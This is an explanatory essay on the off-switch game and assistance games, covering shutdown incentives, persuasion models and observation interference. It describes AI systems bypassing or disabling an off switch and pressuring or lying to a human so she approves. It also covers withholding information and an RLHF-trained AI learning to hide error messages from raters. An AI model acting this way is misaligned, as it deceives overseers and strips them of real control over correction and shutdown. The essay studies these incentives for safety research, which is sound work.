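# When an AI that is uncertain about human goals has reason to influence the decision to switch it off

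## The off-switch game and what it takes as given

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can either let a person switch it off or stop her. It comes out of work on the shutdown problem, the question of whether people would still be able to switch such machines off. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nobody has to program in a survival instinct. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation follows as a subgoal from most objectives. Alan Turing had already mentioned, in a 1951 radio lecture, that people might keep thinking machines in their place by cutting the power at the right moments.

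*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed an answer that needs no special rule about the switch. The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but it does not know what that utility is. If she reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the robot's plan is bad for her, so the robot does better by stopping. Uncertainty about her goals therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

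The robot's reason to accept the human's decision depends on several conditions, most of which concern the human. She must know what the plan is worth to her, her wishes must stay the same whatever the robot does, and she must get to answer. A robot that can affect any of these conditions may also have a reason to influence her decision.

### Moves and payoffs

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one action, a, that the robot might carry out. The action is worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative, and zero stands for what she gets if the robot does nothing. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, write the order of play with an opening move by "Nature", the game theorist's name for chance. Leaving aside the human's mistakes for the moment, it runs as follows:

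1. Nature draws U. The human sees it. The robot knows only how likely the various values are.
2. The robot picks one of three moves. It can bypass the human and do a at once; it can wait, written w(a), which means telling her that it would like to do a and leaving the decision to her; or it can switch itself off, written s.
3. If the robot has waited, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

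Disabling the switch is one way of bypassing, but the move covers any means of acting without giving her the chance to stop it. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human allows | Human switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass, a | U | U |
| Wait, w(a) | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Her choice makes a difference only in the middle row.

### The incentive to wait

Whether waiting pays depends on how she would answer. Her approval policy, π(U), is the probability that she allows the action when it is worth U to her. If the robot waits, it receives U with probability π(U) and nothing otherwise, so on average, over everything the robot thinks U might be, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. A robot that does not wait takes the better of its other two moves. It bypasses her if the action looks good on average and switches itself off if the action looks bad, which is worth max(E[U],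 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot does best to wait when Δ is positive and to decide alone when Δ is negative. Δ is the smaller of −E[U(1 − π(U))] and E[Uπ(U)]. The first term is the expected gain from waiting instead of bypassing the human. These two moves lead to different outcomes only when she stops the action, so waiting avoids the harm she prevents but loses the good she prevents. The second term is the expected gain from waiting instead of switching off, which depends only on the cases where she allows the action.

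Suppose the human is perfectly rational, so she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), because the robot gets U when the action is good and zero when it is bad. That average is at least as high as both the average of U and zero. With a rational human, Δ is therefore never negative, which is the first half of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1. The second half is that Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

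Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Bypassing the human is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the action when it would hurt her. So Δ = 8 − 6 = 2, the expected harm that her veto prevents.

The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident, though it does not disappear. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, bypassing is worth 9.8, waiting is worth 9.9, and Δ has dropped to 0.1. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses an example from Russell with a continuous range of values, in which a digital assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks that the booking is worth anything between −40 and 60 to its owner, with all values equally likely, booking outright is worth 10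 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the figures are 40 and 40.5.

The robot gains from waiting only because her answer depends on U. Suppose she allowed the action 80 per cent of the time, whatever it was worth. Waiting in the +10/−10 example would then be worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, less than the 6 from bypassing her. The robot learns nothing from a switch that goes off at random, so it has good reason to disable it.

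Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. On Good's assumptions, someone who can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. Neth points out that the comparison is imperfect, because a decision maker who has looked at evidence can still choose any option, while a robot that waits has handed the choice to the human and cannot overrule her. This difference is harmless as long as her answers are always right, because the robot would have followed them anyway.

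### When the human makes mistakes

The human will sometimes answer wrongly. The effect is clearest for a robot that knows U exactly, because it has nothing to average over. If U is positive, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)); if U is negative, Δ = Uπ(U). (The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swaps these two cases, but the definition of Δ gives them in this order and the conclusion stands.) Neither expression can be positive, so a robot that is sure of the human's goals gains nothing by asking, and it does worse on average if she might make a mistake.

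For an uncertain robot, waiting also has a benefit that can offset that loss. Wängberg and colleagues give a formula for the value of waiting under any belief about U and any error rate. The formula is correct in the proof of their main theorem but has a wrong subscript in the theorem's statement. In the running example, suppose the human blocks a good action with probability x and allows a bad one with probability y. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − x) − 2y, which is 2 − 8x − 2y more than bypassing her. Wrongly blocking reduces the value of waiting four times as much as wrongly allowing at the same rate, because good cases are four times as common. A human who catches every bad action but also blocks a quarter of the good ones leaves the robot with no incentive to wait. A human who approves everything also leaves it with no incentive, because waiting for her has the same result as bypassing her.

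Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one particular model of error, the noisily rational human, who errs at random and less often when more is at stake. Her approval policy is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more noise. (Some other papers use the letter the opposite way.) At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit she ends up tossing a coin. For the action worth +10 or −10 the numbers come out like this:

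| β | Chance of a wrong answer | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 7.93 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.81 | 0.81 |
| about 7.2 | 20% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 26.9% | 5.31 | −0.69 |
| no limit | 50% | 3.00 | −3.00 |

If the human answers wrongly more than one time in five, the robot does better to act without asking. When the stakes rise to +100 and −100, the same human, at β = 10, errs only about once in 22,000 decisions. This is a rather optimistic picture of human error, because people who misunderstand a plan can be wrong about it precisely when the stakes are high.

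Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, a case where Δ ought to be negative. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler could hardly tell that something was wrong with the driving, much less respond sensibly. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

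Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her approval rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The first is the gain from her overruling it in the right cases rather than at random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. With a perfectly rational human, a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8 (the same as in the +10/−10 gamble), the terms are about 2.41 and 1.36, so Δ is about 1.05. If her approval on average falls as the action improves, the first term is negative and waiting cannot be best.

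The calculation in the toddler case uses the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. Neth makes this point with the hotel example. If the assistant puts the value of the booking between −10 and 90, and its owner's answer misleads it, in either direction, with probability ε, then asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking outright is worth 40. The assistant will therefore book without asking if the chance of error is more than about 1.2 per cent. This is fine if the assistant's confidence is well founded. But the assistant was designed to be uncertain because nobody knows how to write down a person's goals correctly, and Neth sees no reason to think that writing down the right starting beliefs about those goals is any easier. He also doubts that real systems would always maximise expected utility or update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, both of which the argument needs.

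Designers might respond by making the robot less certain about its user's goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this helps only up to a point. In their simulations, the robot is most useful to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, but too much makes the robot propose poor actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

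A robot can also have too little uncertainty because it ignores possible error in what it has learned about the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the game so that the robot first learns the human's preferences from her choices. In 1,000 simulated games, the robot estimated her utility from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to her, while robots that also tracked the uncertainty of the estimate sometimes did. The paper also shows that if sending messages carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot can tolerate a small penalty, but in the +10/−10 example a penalty above 2 would remove its incentive to ask.

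### Assistance games, optimal pairs and best responses

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a single payoff that depends on a goal only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal version, called CIRL. In a CIRL game, the human learns the goal at the start, and the goal never changes. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, each chooses an action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The robot learns about the goal by watching what the human does. In the off-switch game, the hidden goal is a single number, U, and the human acts at most once.

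A common payoff means that both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense, but they can still disagree. Wängberg and colleagues prefer to treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative because, they argue, a robot that thinks the human has poor judgement is in conflict with her over what is good for her, even while it tries to maximise her payoff.

A policy is a rule for what a player does after anything the player might have observed. Two standards for judging policies recur in this literature. The first is an optimal policy pair, which has one policy for each player and the highest expected common payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two can do if they can coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal. The second is a best response, the policy that does best given a particular policy for the other player.

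The small example shows the difference. In the optimal pair, the robot waits and the human allows the action exactly when it is good, which is worth 8. If the human would always press the switch, the robot's best response is to bypass her, which is worth 6. Her policy then never takes effect, so always pressing is as good a response as any other. Each policy is a best response to the other, but the pair is worth 2 less than the optimal one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) notes that every optimal pair consists of mutual best responses, but this example shows that not every pair of mutual best responses is optimal. The figures for the noisily rational human are best-response figures, calculated by treating her mistakes as fixed and finding the robot's best response to them.

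### Three things the robot cannot change

In all of these calculations, the robot's choice does not change U or π. The game gives the robot no way to influence the human, where influence means anything the robot does that changes the human's approval policy, whether by true information, selection, falsehood or pressure. Three features of the game rule it out.

The human's knowledge is fixed. She sees U before the robot acts, and the proposal w(a) identifies the action without adding evidence or argument. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) singles out the assumption that she knows everything the robot knows as a major limitation, because a robot with private information may do better not to ask even a perfectly rational human.

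The human's preferences are fixed too. Nature draws U before the robot moves, and no later move changes it. Neth observes that the proposal itself might alter her preferences, and that a robot could have a reason to make them easier to satisfy, but he sets the matter aside.

The robot can deny her the chance to respond by bypassing her, and the payoff table includes the result of that choice. But once it decides to wait, it cannot tamper with her reply and must do as she decides. Replying does not lower her payoff, and she has no deadline. The robot cannot propose the action and quietly begin it. Nor can it disable the switch, learn her goal from some other source and then decide for itself, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a richer model might allow this.

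A robot with such moves could use them honestly. When the human has β = 10, it expects 5.31 from waiting and 6 from bypassing her. If it could explain the action well enough to make her answers perfect, waiting would be worth 8. But the robot gains from any change in her answers that it estimates will raise the expected value of U, whether it causes the change by explaining or by other means.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out a great deal. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for more complicated situations, which here might involve many humans and many machines, long interactions, communication, deception and physical coercion. Researchers still build on this simple model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recovers it as the special case in which the human always checks and can only permit or shut down, and Tong (2026),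 in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on the robot's side and repeated rounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe that their main lesson, that a machine should be unsure how good its actions are, carries over to the richer settings. Theorem 1 does not settle this conjecture, because a robot could use communication, deception or coercion to change the human's answer or to act without it.

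## A robot that can talk the human into an answer

One extra move in the off-switch game lets the robot influence the human. After it proposes the action and before she decides, the robot can speak to her, which changes her approval policy from π to π′. It might explain the plan, flatter her, show her half the evidence or wear her down. The rest of the game is unchanged, so she still gives an answer and the robot still obeys it.

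### The gain from influence and its ceiling

The formulas that follow are a new derivation from the equation for Δ that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published. Waiting is worth E[πU] if the robot stays silent and E[π′U] if it speaks, so by speaking it gains

E[(π′ − π)U]

The robot takes this average over its own beliefs about U. It gains when she becomes more likely to approve a good action or less likely to approve a bad one. The best policy it could give her approves every good action and stops every bad one, so the gain can never exceed

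E[max(U, 0)] − E[πU]

This ceiling is the loss the robot expects from her mistakes, which is the good she would block plus the harm she would allow. It is zero for a rational human who knows U, because she already answers as well as anyone could, so the robot's influence can only leave her answers the same or make them worse. Theorem 1 assumes the same kind of human when it shows that waiting is safe, and no ordinary person meets that assumption.

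Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and the human answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes. Wängberg and colleagues call such a person p-rational, with p = 0.7. If the robot says nothing, waiting for the human's answer is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 5.

| What the robot does first | She approves a good action | She approves a bad action | Value of waiting | Gain |
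|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 70% | 30% | 5 | 0 |
| Talks her into always approving | 100% | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Informs her until she is right 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Informs her perfectly | 100% | 0% | 8 | 3 |

Here the robot does best to inform her. But waiting for a human who is right with probability p is worth 10p − 2, which is more than the 6 from talking her into saying yes only if p is above 0.8. If the robot's explanations could raise p only to 75 per cent, it would do better to talk her into it. The same would be true if the time and trouble of raising p to 95 per cent reduced the payoff by more than 1.5 and a bit of pressure didn't reduce it at all.

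A standard identity splits the gain into two parts:

E[(π′ − π)U] = E[π′ − π] × E[U] + Cov(π′ − π, U)

The first part comes from making her approve more often. The second, a covariance, is positive if the extra approvals go to the better actions. Informing her to the 95 per cent level gains 0.9 from the first part and 1.6 from the second. Talking her into always approving gains 2.28 from the first but loses 1.28 on the second, because it removes the small contribution her judgement had made.

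Explanation is more attractive than pressure because the robot is uncertain whether the action is good. Perfect information beats automatic approval by 8 − 6 = 2, which is the Δ of Theorem 1 for a rational human. Like Δ, this advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and a robot that is certain the action is good has no preference between the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot which knows what the human wants, and expects her to choose badly, "should take steps to prevent that suboptimality". In their game, the robot can do this only by taking the decision away from her, but a robot that can talk could also try to influence her choice.

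### Asking when the answer is certain

If the robot can make the human approve everything, then π′ = 1 and waiting is worth E[U], the same as bypassing her. So a robot can "wait", in the game's sense, and still leave her no real decision.

This makes Δ a poor measure of her control. With the 70 per cent human, a silent robot would bypass her, because bypassing her is worth 6 and asking is worth 5. A robot that can secure her approval loses nothing by asking. More generally, if a robot can secure whichever answer it likes, its incentive to wait is never negative, even if she would otherwise have answered by tossing a coin. The test of whether she is in control is whether her answer still depends on U.

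Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, as a possible extension, a penalty for disabling the off switch. Suppose bypassing the 70 per cent human in any way reduces the robot's payoff by 0.5. Bypassing her is then worth 5.5, while talking her into approval is still worth 6. The penalty stops the robot from disabling the switch but gives her no more say than before.

A robot that expects its action to do harm can have reason to argue for its own shutdown. If the odds are reversed, so that the action is good with probability 0.2 and bad with probability 0.8, waiting for the human who is right 70 per cent of the time is worth −1, because she lets too many bad actions through. If the robot persuades her to refuse every time, it gets 0, the same as if it had switched itself off. The model gives the robot no wish to survive, so its estimate of U determines which way it tries to persuade her.

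### What a listener who knows the robot's motives will believe

So far the robot could bring about any π′ it liked. A listener who understands why the robot is speaking is harder to influence. Economists have three standard models of such a listener, which differ in what the speaker can do. They call the speaker the sender and the listener the receiver, and assume that the receiver is rational but lacks information.

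An example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) can be used to compare all three. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge always acquits and is right 70 per cent of the time.

In a cheap talk model, the sender can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. If one message made the judge more likely to convict, the prosecutor would send it in every case, so the judge would have no reason to believe it. The result is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) notes that every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that when the sender always wants the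 same one of two actions, none of the game's equilibria is better than babbling.

Talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose that a number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to match it, the sender wants her to overshoot it by 0.1, and each side's loss is the square of the miss. Wolitzky's equations give at most two meaningful messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the receiver to choose 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the sender would like her to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both. Finer messages would break down because the sender would shade them upwards. If the sender wants an overshoot of 0.25 or more, no message means anything. (Kono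 and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the 1982 paper, found errors in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem was correct.)

In a disclosure model, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes the worst about anything he conceals, so a salesman with the best possible facts reveals them. Silence then implies that the facts are less than the best, so a salesman with the next best facts reveals his too, and so on down. In equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

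Milgrom points out that full disclosure relies heavily on the buyer's ability to tell that the salesman is hiding something. An overseer who doesn't know what a robot knows cannot tell whether it is hiding something. Milgrom also shows that if the buyer can take in only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this and is not fooled, but she decides with less information. Full disclosure can also fail when the receiver has her own information, as the human does in the off-switch game. Harbaugh and To (2005) found that mediocre senders are then the most eager to announce good news, so announcing it can make a sender look bad, and better senders may keep quiet.

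In Bayesian persuasion, the sender, here a prosecutor, instead chooses in advance how to investigate. The judge sees his choice, and he must report the result honestly. When 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, his best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge then sees "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows how the prosecutor set up the investigation.

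Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate the last row of this table. The other two rows apply the older models to the same trial. Disclosure here means that the prosecutor has proof of whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge knows he has it.

| Model | What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Claim anything | 0% | 70% |
| Disclosure | Withhold proof but not falsify it | 30% | 100% |
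| Bayesian persuasion | Design the investigation, then report honestly | 60% | 70% |

In Bayesian persuasion, the judge hears only honest reports of what the agreed procedure found, yet she is no better off than if she had heard nothing. Honest reporting protects her much less than one might expect when the other side chooses what to investigate. This matters for rules that require a robot to be truthful, which a later case covers. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and disclosure as two ends of a range. Lying carries no penalty in cheap talk and is impossible in disclosure, so a robot that is penalized for lying falls somewhere between them.

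### When the robot and the human share a payoff

Unlike the prosecutor, who does not care whether the defendant is guilty, the robot in an assistance game cares about exactly what the human cares about, which removes most of its reason to mislead her. Suppose the robot knows whether an action is worth +10 or −10, while the human knows only that it is good with probability 0.3 and answers rationally. On her own she refuses, which is worth 0. If the robot tells her the truth, she approves only in the good cases, which is worth 3 on average, and no other way of talking to her does better. When she believes the action is good with probability q, the payoff they share is max(0, 20q − 10). This function is convex, meaning that she does better on average when information spreads her beliefs out, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with a convex payoff does best to reveal everything.

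Cheap talk is enough here, since Wolitzky shows that with common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. But the babbling equilibrium also remains. If the human ignores whatever the robot says, the robot has no reason to say anything useful, and both get 0. This is another pair of mutual best responses that is worse than the optimal pair. When she can take in only a few facts, a robot that shares her interests would choose those that most improve her decision, whereas Milgrom's salesman chooses the most flattering. Choosing this way can still mean hiding things from her, as the next case shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together, short of full agreement, can reduce how much the sender reveals.

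Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result for messages from the human to the robot. A human has no incentive to deceive a robot that maximises her payoff. The one exception is a human whose judgement is noisy. If a passing error makes a good plan look bad to her, her best option may seem to be sending a message that makes the robot underrate the plan.

This problem is sharper when the robot does the talking. Suppose its evidence makes the action 80 per cent likely to be good, with stakes of +10 and −10 as before, and the human will approve only if she is at least 90 per cent sure. If the robot reports honestly, she refuses, and the payoff is 0. If it says "95 per cent" and she believes it, she approves, and the expected payoff is 6, so the robot has lied for her own good. When the two share a payoff, honesty is the robot's best policy if she uses what she hears correctly, but the robot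 can have a reason to lie if it thinks she uses it badly.

### When the robot is wrong about what she wants

In the last example, the robot may have misread her. Someone who refuses below 90 per cent could be too cautious, or she could be perfectly rational and think that a bad outcome is nine times as bad as a good one is good. Her refusals look the same either way. If the true stakes are +10 and −90, approving at 80 per cent is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the lie leaves her 10 worse off than refusing would have. The losses the robot attributes to her mistakes, and so counts as room for improvement, can result entirely from its own mistakes about her.

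A robot that misjudges how likely an action is to be good can hurt the human by pressing her to approve it, but not by really informing her. Suppose the human from the earlier example, who is right 70 per cent of the time, faces an action that is good with probability 0.3, though the robot believes 0.8. If the robot leaves her alone, waiting for her answer is worth 0 on average. If it talks her into always approving, it expects to gain 1, but the true average falls to −4. If it informs her until she is right 95 per cent of the time, it expects to gain 2.5, and the true average does rise by 2.5. Raising her accuracy by 25 percentage points adds a quarter of the average size of U, whatever the odds that U is positive. Pressure does harm here because it stops her from correcting the robot's error when she answers.

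A rational listener is safer, but she too can lose most of what the robot could have given her. Suppose the robot knows whether the action is good, with a 30 per cent chance that it is, but misjudges the payoff in the bad case. If it thinks the harm is −2 when it is really −10, nothing changes, because it still wants her to refuse. If it thinks the bad case is worth +2 to her, it wants approval every time, as the prosecutor does. If it can also commit to a way of reporting, as the prosecutor can, it expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 from copying his investigation, against 3 from telling her everything. She then gets 0, when telling her everything would have given her 3. The robot still means well but has the sign of one payoff wrong, which is the kind of fault that the researcher Ryan Carey builds into his examples of robots with faulty reward functions.

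### Persuasion models in recent work on AI

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these models to AI advisers, but they differ on which one fits. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for Bayesian persuasion. Developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people give better ratings when they believe the model did as they asked, so training selects text that produces this belief. The argument is plausible for the sender but weaker for the receiver, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while few users know anything similar about a language model. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) points to a limit on what the sender knows. Its prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants, but not how many are guilty. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, anywhere from 20 to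 70 per cent of them could be guilty. A robot that has seen only how often people approve its plans would be in much the same position.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks three kinds of communication from least to most trustworthy as cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The trial is a counterexample to ranking persuasion above disclosure, since the judge gets every verdict right under disclosure but does no better under persuasion than by guessing from the base rate. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests how honest language models are when their preferences differ from the user's, and compares their messages with those expected in the cheap-talk equilibrium.

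In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much a human can learn from an adviser that simply wants approval. In their model, the human makes n yes-or-no guesses and wants as many as possible to be right, while the AI knows the answers and wants her to guess yes as often as possible. One can read each guess as a decision to approve or reject a proposal, which may be good or bad. They prove that when the AI persuades as well as it can, she gets at most 1.5 times as many right as she would with no adviser, and that she gains nothing if the proposals are independent.

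In the proof, the AI makes up a decoy list at random, using the same odds as for the real one, and shows her both without saying which is which. Each is equally likely to be real, so she may as well approve any proposal that is good on either. With ten proposals that each have a 30 per cent chance of being good, the decoy gets the AI 5.1 approvals on average, though only three proposals are good. An AI that persuades optimally gets at least as many, so at least 2.1 approvals must be wrong and she is right about at most 7.9 of the ten. Without the AI she would reject everything and be right about seven. Yachbes and Tardos also construct a case with six proposals in which she does 39/31, or about 1.26, times as well as on her own, so the true limit is between 1.26 and 1.5. This is a limit on how much the AI can help her. She is safe from harm in the model only because she is rational and knows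 how the AI chooses its signals.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops that protection and lets the AI lie. The human in the model, a designer, knows that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The AI sees an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent and reports how it relates to the need for treatment, and the designer acts on the report. In both the best and the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. At best, the AI says so, and the designer gets 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie, because it agrees with the known total of 40 per cent, and so treats the 60 per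 cent who don't need it and gets −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0.

Both papers have a single adviser. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether several misaligned advisers can make up for each other's faults. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems that each favour their own sponsor's drugs. No single system shares the doctor's goals, but the biases cancel out, so a weighted combination of the systems' goals matches hers. They prove that if such a combination exists, and a perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to the best decision, she does just as well in every equilibrium with the misaligned ones. In an experiment, they reworded one prompt 100 times to produce slightly different AI judges of 1,000 ethical scenarios, and a weighted mix of the judges came closer to the original than the best single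 judge did. The result depends on the biases pointing in different directions. If every robot is biased towards getting its plan approved, no weighting of their goals removes that bias, and consulting more robots does not restore the guarantee.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to tell the AI less, which works even with a single adviser whose goals nobody knows. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that picks out 1 per cent of them, a lie can cause the designer to treat at most that 1 per cent wrongly, but honest advice can't help more than 1 per cent either. The designer has to choose how much the AI's advice can affect the decision before finding out whether the AI is honest.

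## Hiding options to pass on what the robot knows

A robot that cannot speak to the human can still influence her by changing what she sees. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some assistance games, the robot does best by hiding things from a perfectly rational human, even though it shares her payoff and showing them would carry no direct penalty.

### A software list with versions missing

In their example, a human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. She types a command that lists the versions she can download, but only some of these work with the other software on her machine, and the list does not show which. The robot knows which versions are compatible but cannot tell her. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks one to install, and both players receive a payoff of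 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

The robot can hide any combination of the ten versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible moves, only one of which hides nothing. In the formal game, it does not know which versions are available, so each player has half of the information needed for a good choice. At least one version always works, and all combinations that meet this condition are equally likely. The robot knows what she wants, so uncertainty about her goal does not affect its choice.

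If the robot hides nothing, she picks blindly among the available versions and, on these assumptions, gets a working one about 53 per cent of the time. If the robot hides every incompatible version, everything left on the list works, so she succeeds every time. She doesn't have to decode anything, or even know that the robot has changed the list.

### When one signal is more informative than another

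Emmons and colleagues define what the robot has done using a method of comparing signals from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had only the first could produce the second from it. An exact temperature reading is more informative than a light that comes on below freezing, because anyone with the reading can work out whether the light is on. It is also more informative than a reading with random error, because anyone with the exact reading could add the error. The degraded version is called a garbling.

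Formally, let P(x | s) be the probability of observing x when the state of the world is s, and let P̂(y | s) be the same thing for another signal. P is at least as informative as P̂ if there is a rule F, which turns x into y with probability F(y | x), such that

P̂(y | s) = Σₓ F(y | x) P(x | s) for every state s

The same F must work in every state, because the person who applies it doesn't know the state. If no such rule leads back from P̂ to P, then P is strictly more informative. Blackwell proved in 1951 that P is at least as informative as P̂ exactly when every decision maker, whatever her goals, can expect to do at least as well with P as with P̂. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. Many pairs of signals have no ranking. For example, a list of compatible versions and a list of available versions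 can't be ranked, because nobody could produce either one from the other.

A robot's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative observation, whatever she was doing at the time. Requiring equal effects excludes cases where the robot shows her less because it is doing something useful instead. Hiding version 7 meets the definition because anyone with the full list can cross out version 7 to get the shortened list, but someone with only the shortened list can't tell whether version 7 was on the full one.

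Emmons and colleagues concede that the definition of interference doesn't account for what the human already knows. A robot may count as interfering if it keeps her from seeing which version of Linux her machine runs, even if she has already seen it.

### A robot with nothing private to pass on

In another of their examples, the robot installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The robot can leave logging off, and the human will see nothing, or turn it on, and she will see a success or failure message. She then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, and not running it is worth 0.

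With logging off, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. In the optimal pair, the robot turns logging on and lets her see its failures.

Theorem 4.2 generalises this to every game in which the robot has no private information, meaning that anyone who saw the human's observations could work out the robot's. Every such game has an optimal pair in which the robot takes no interfering actions. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start from an optimal pair in which the robot interferes and replace each interfering action with the more informative alternative. The human now sees more, but she can garble it herself with the rule F and act just as she would have on the poorer signal, so the new pair earns as much as the old one. This works because she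 knows everything the robot has observed, and so knows when it would have interfered.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to produce what people rate highly. The AI in its example also installs software, and it can send error messages where nobody will see them. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the AI hid a failed installation or left the system alone. If she tends to assume that nothing failed, hiding the error gets a better rating, and the AI learns to hide errors. The results differ because the robot in the logging game gains only if the experiment runs on a working installation, while an AI trained with RLHF gains whenever its work looks good to the rater.

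### Private information and the missing channel

The proof of Theorem 4.2 fails for the software list because the human cannot turn the full list into the shortened one. She doesn't know which versions the robot would have hidden. To avoid ever interfering, the robot must leave the list alone every time, which brings her success rate back to 53 per cent. The game therefore proves Proposition 4.4, which states that in some games every optimal pair requires the robot to take interfering actions. This holds even though she reads the list naively, meaning she plays a best response to a robot that never interferes.

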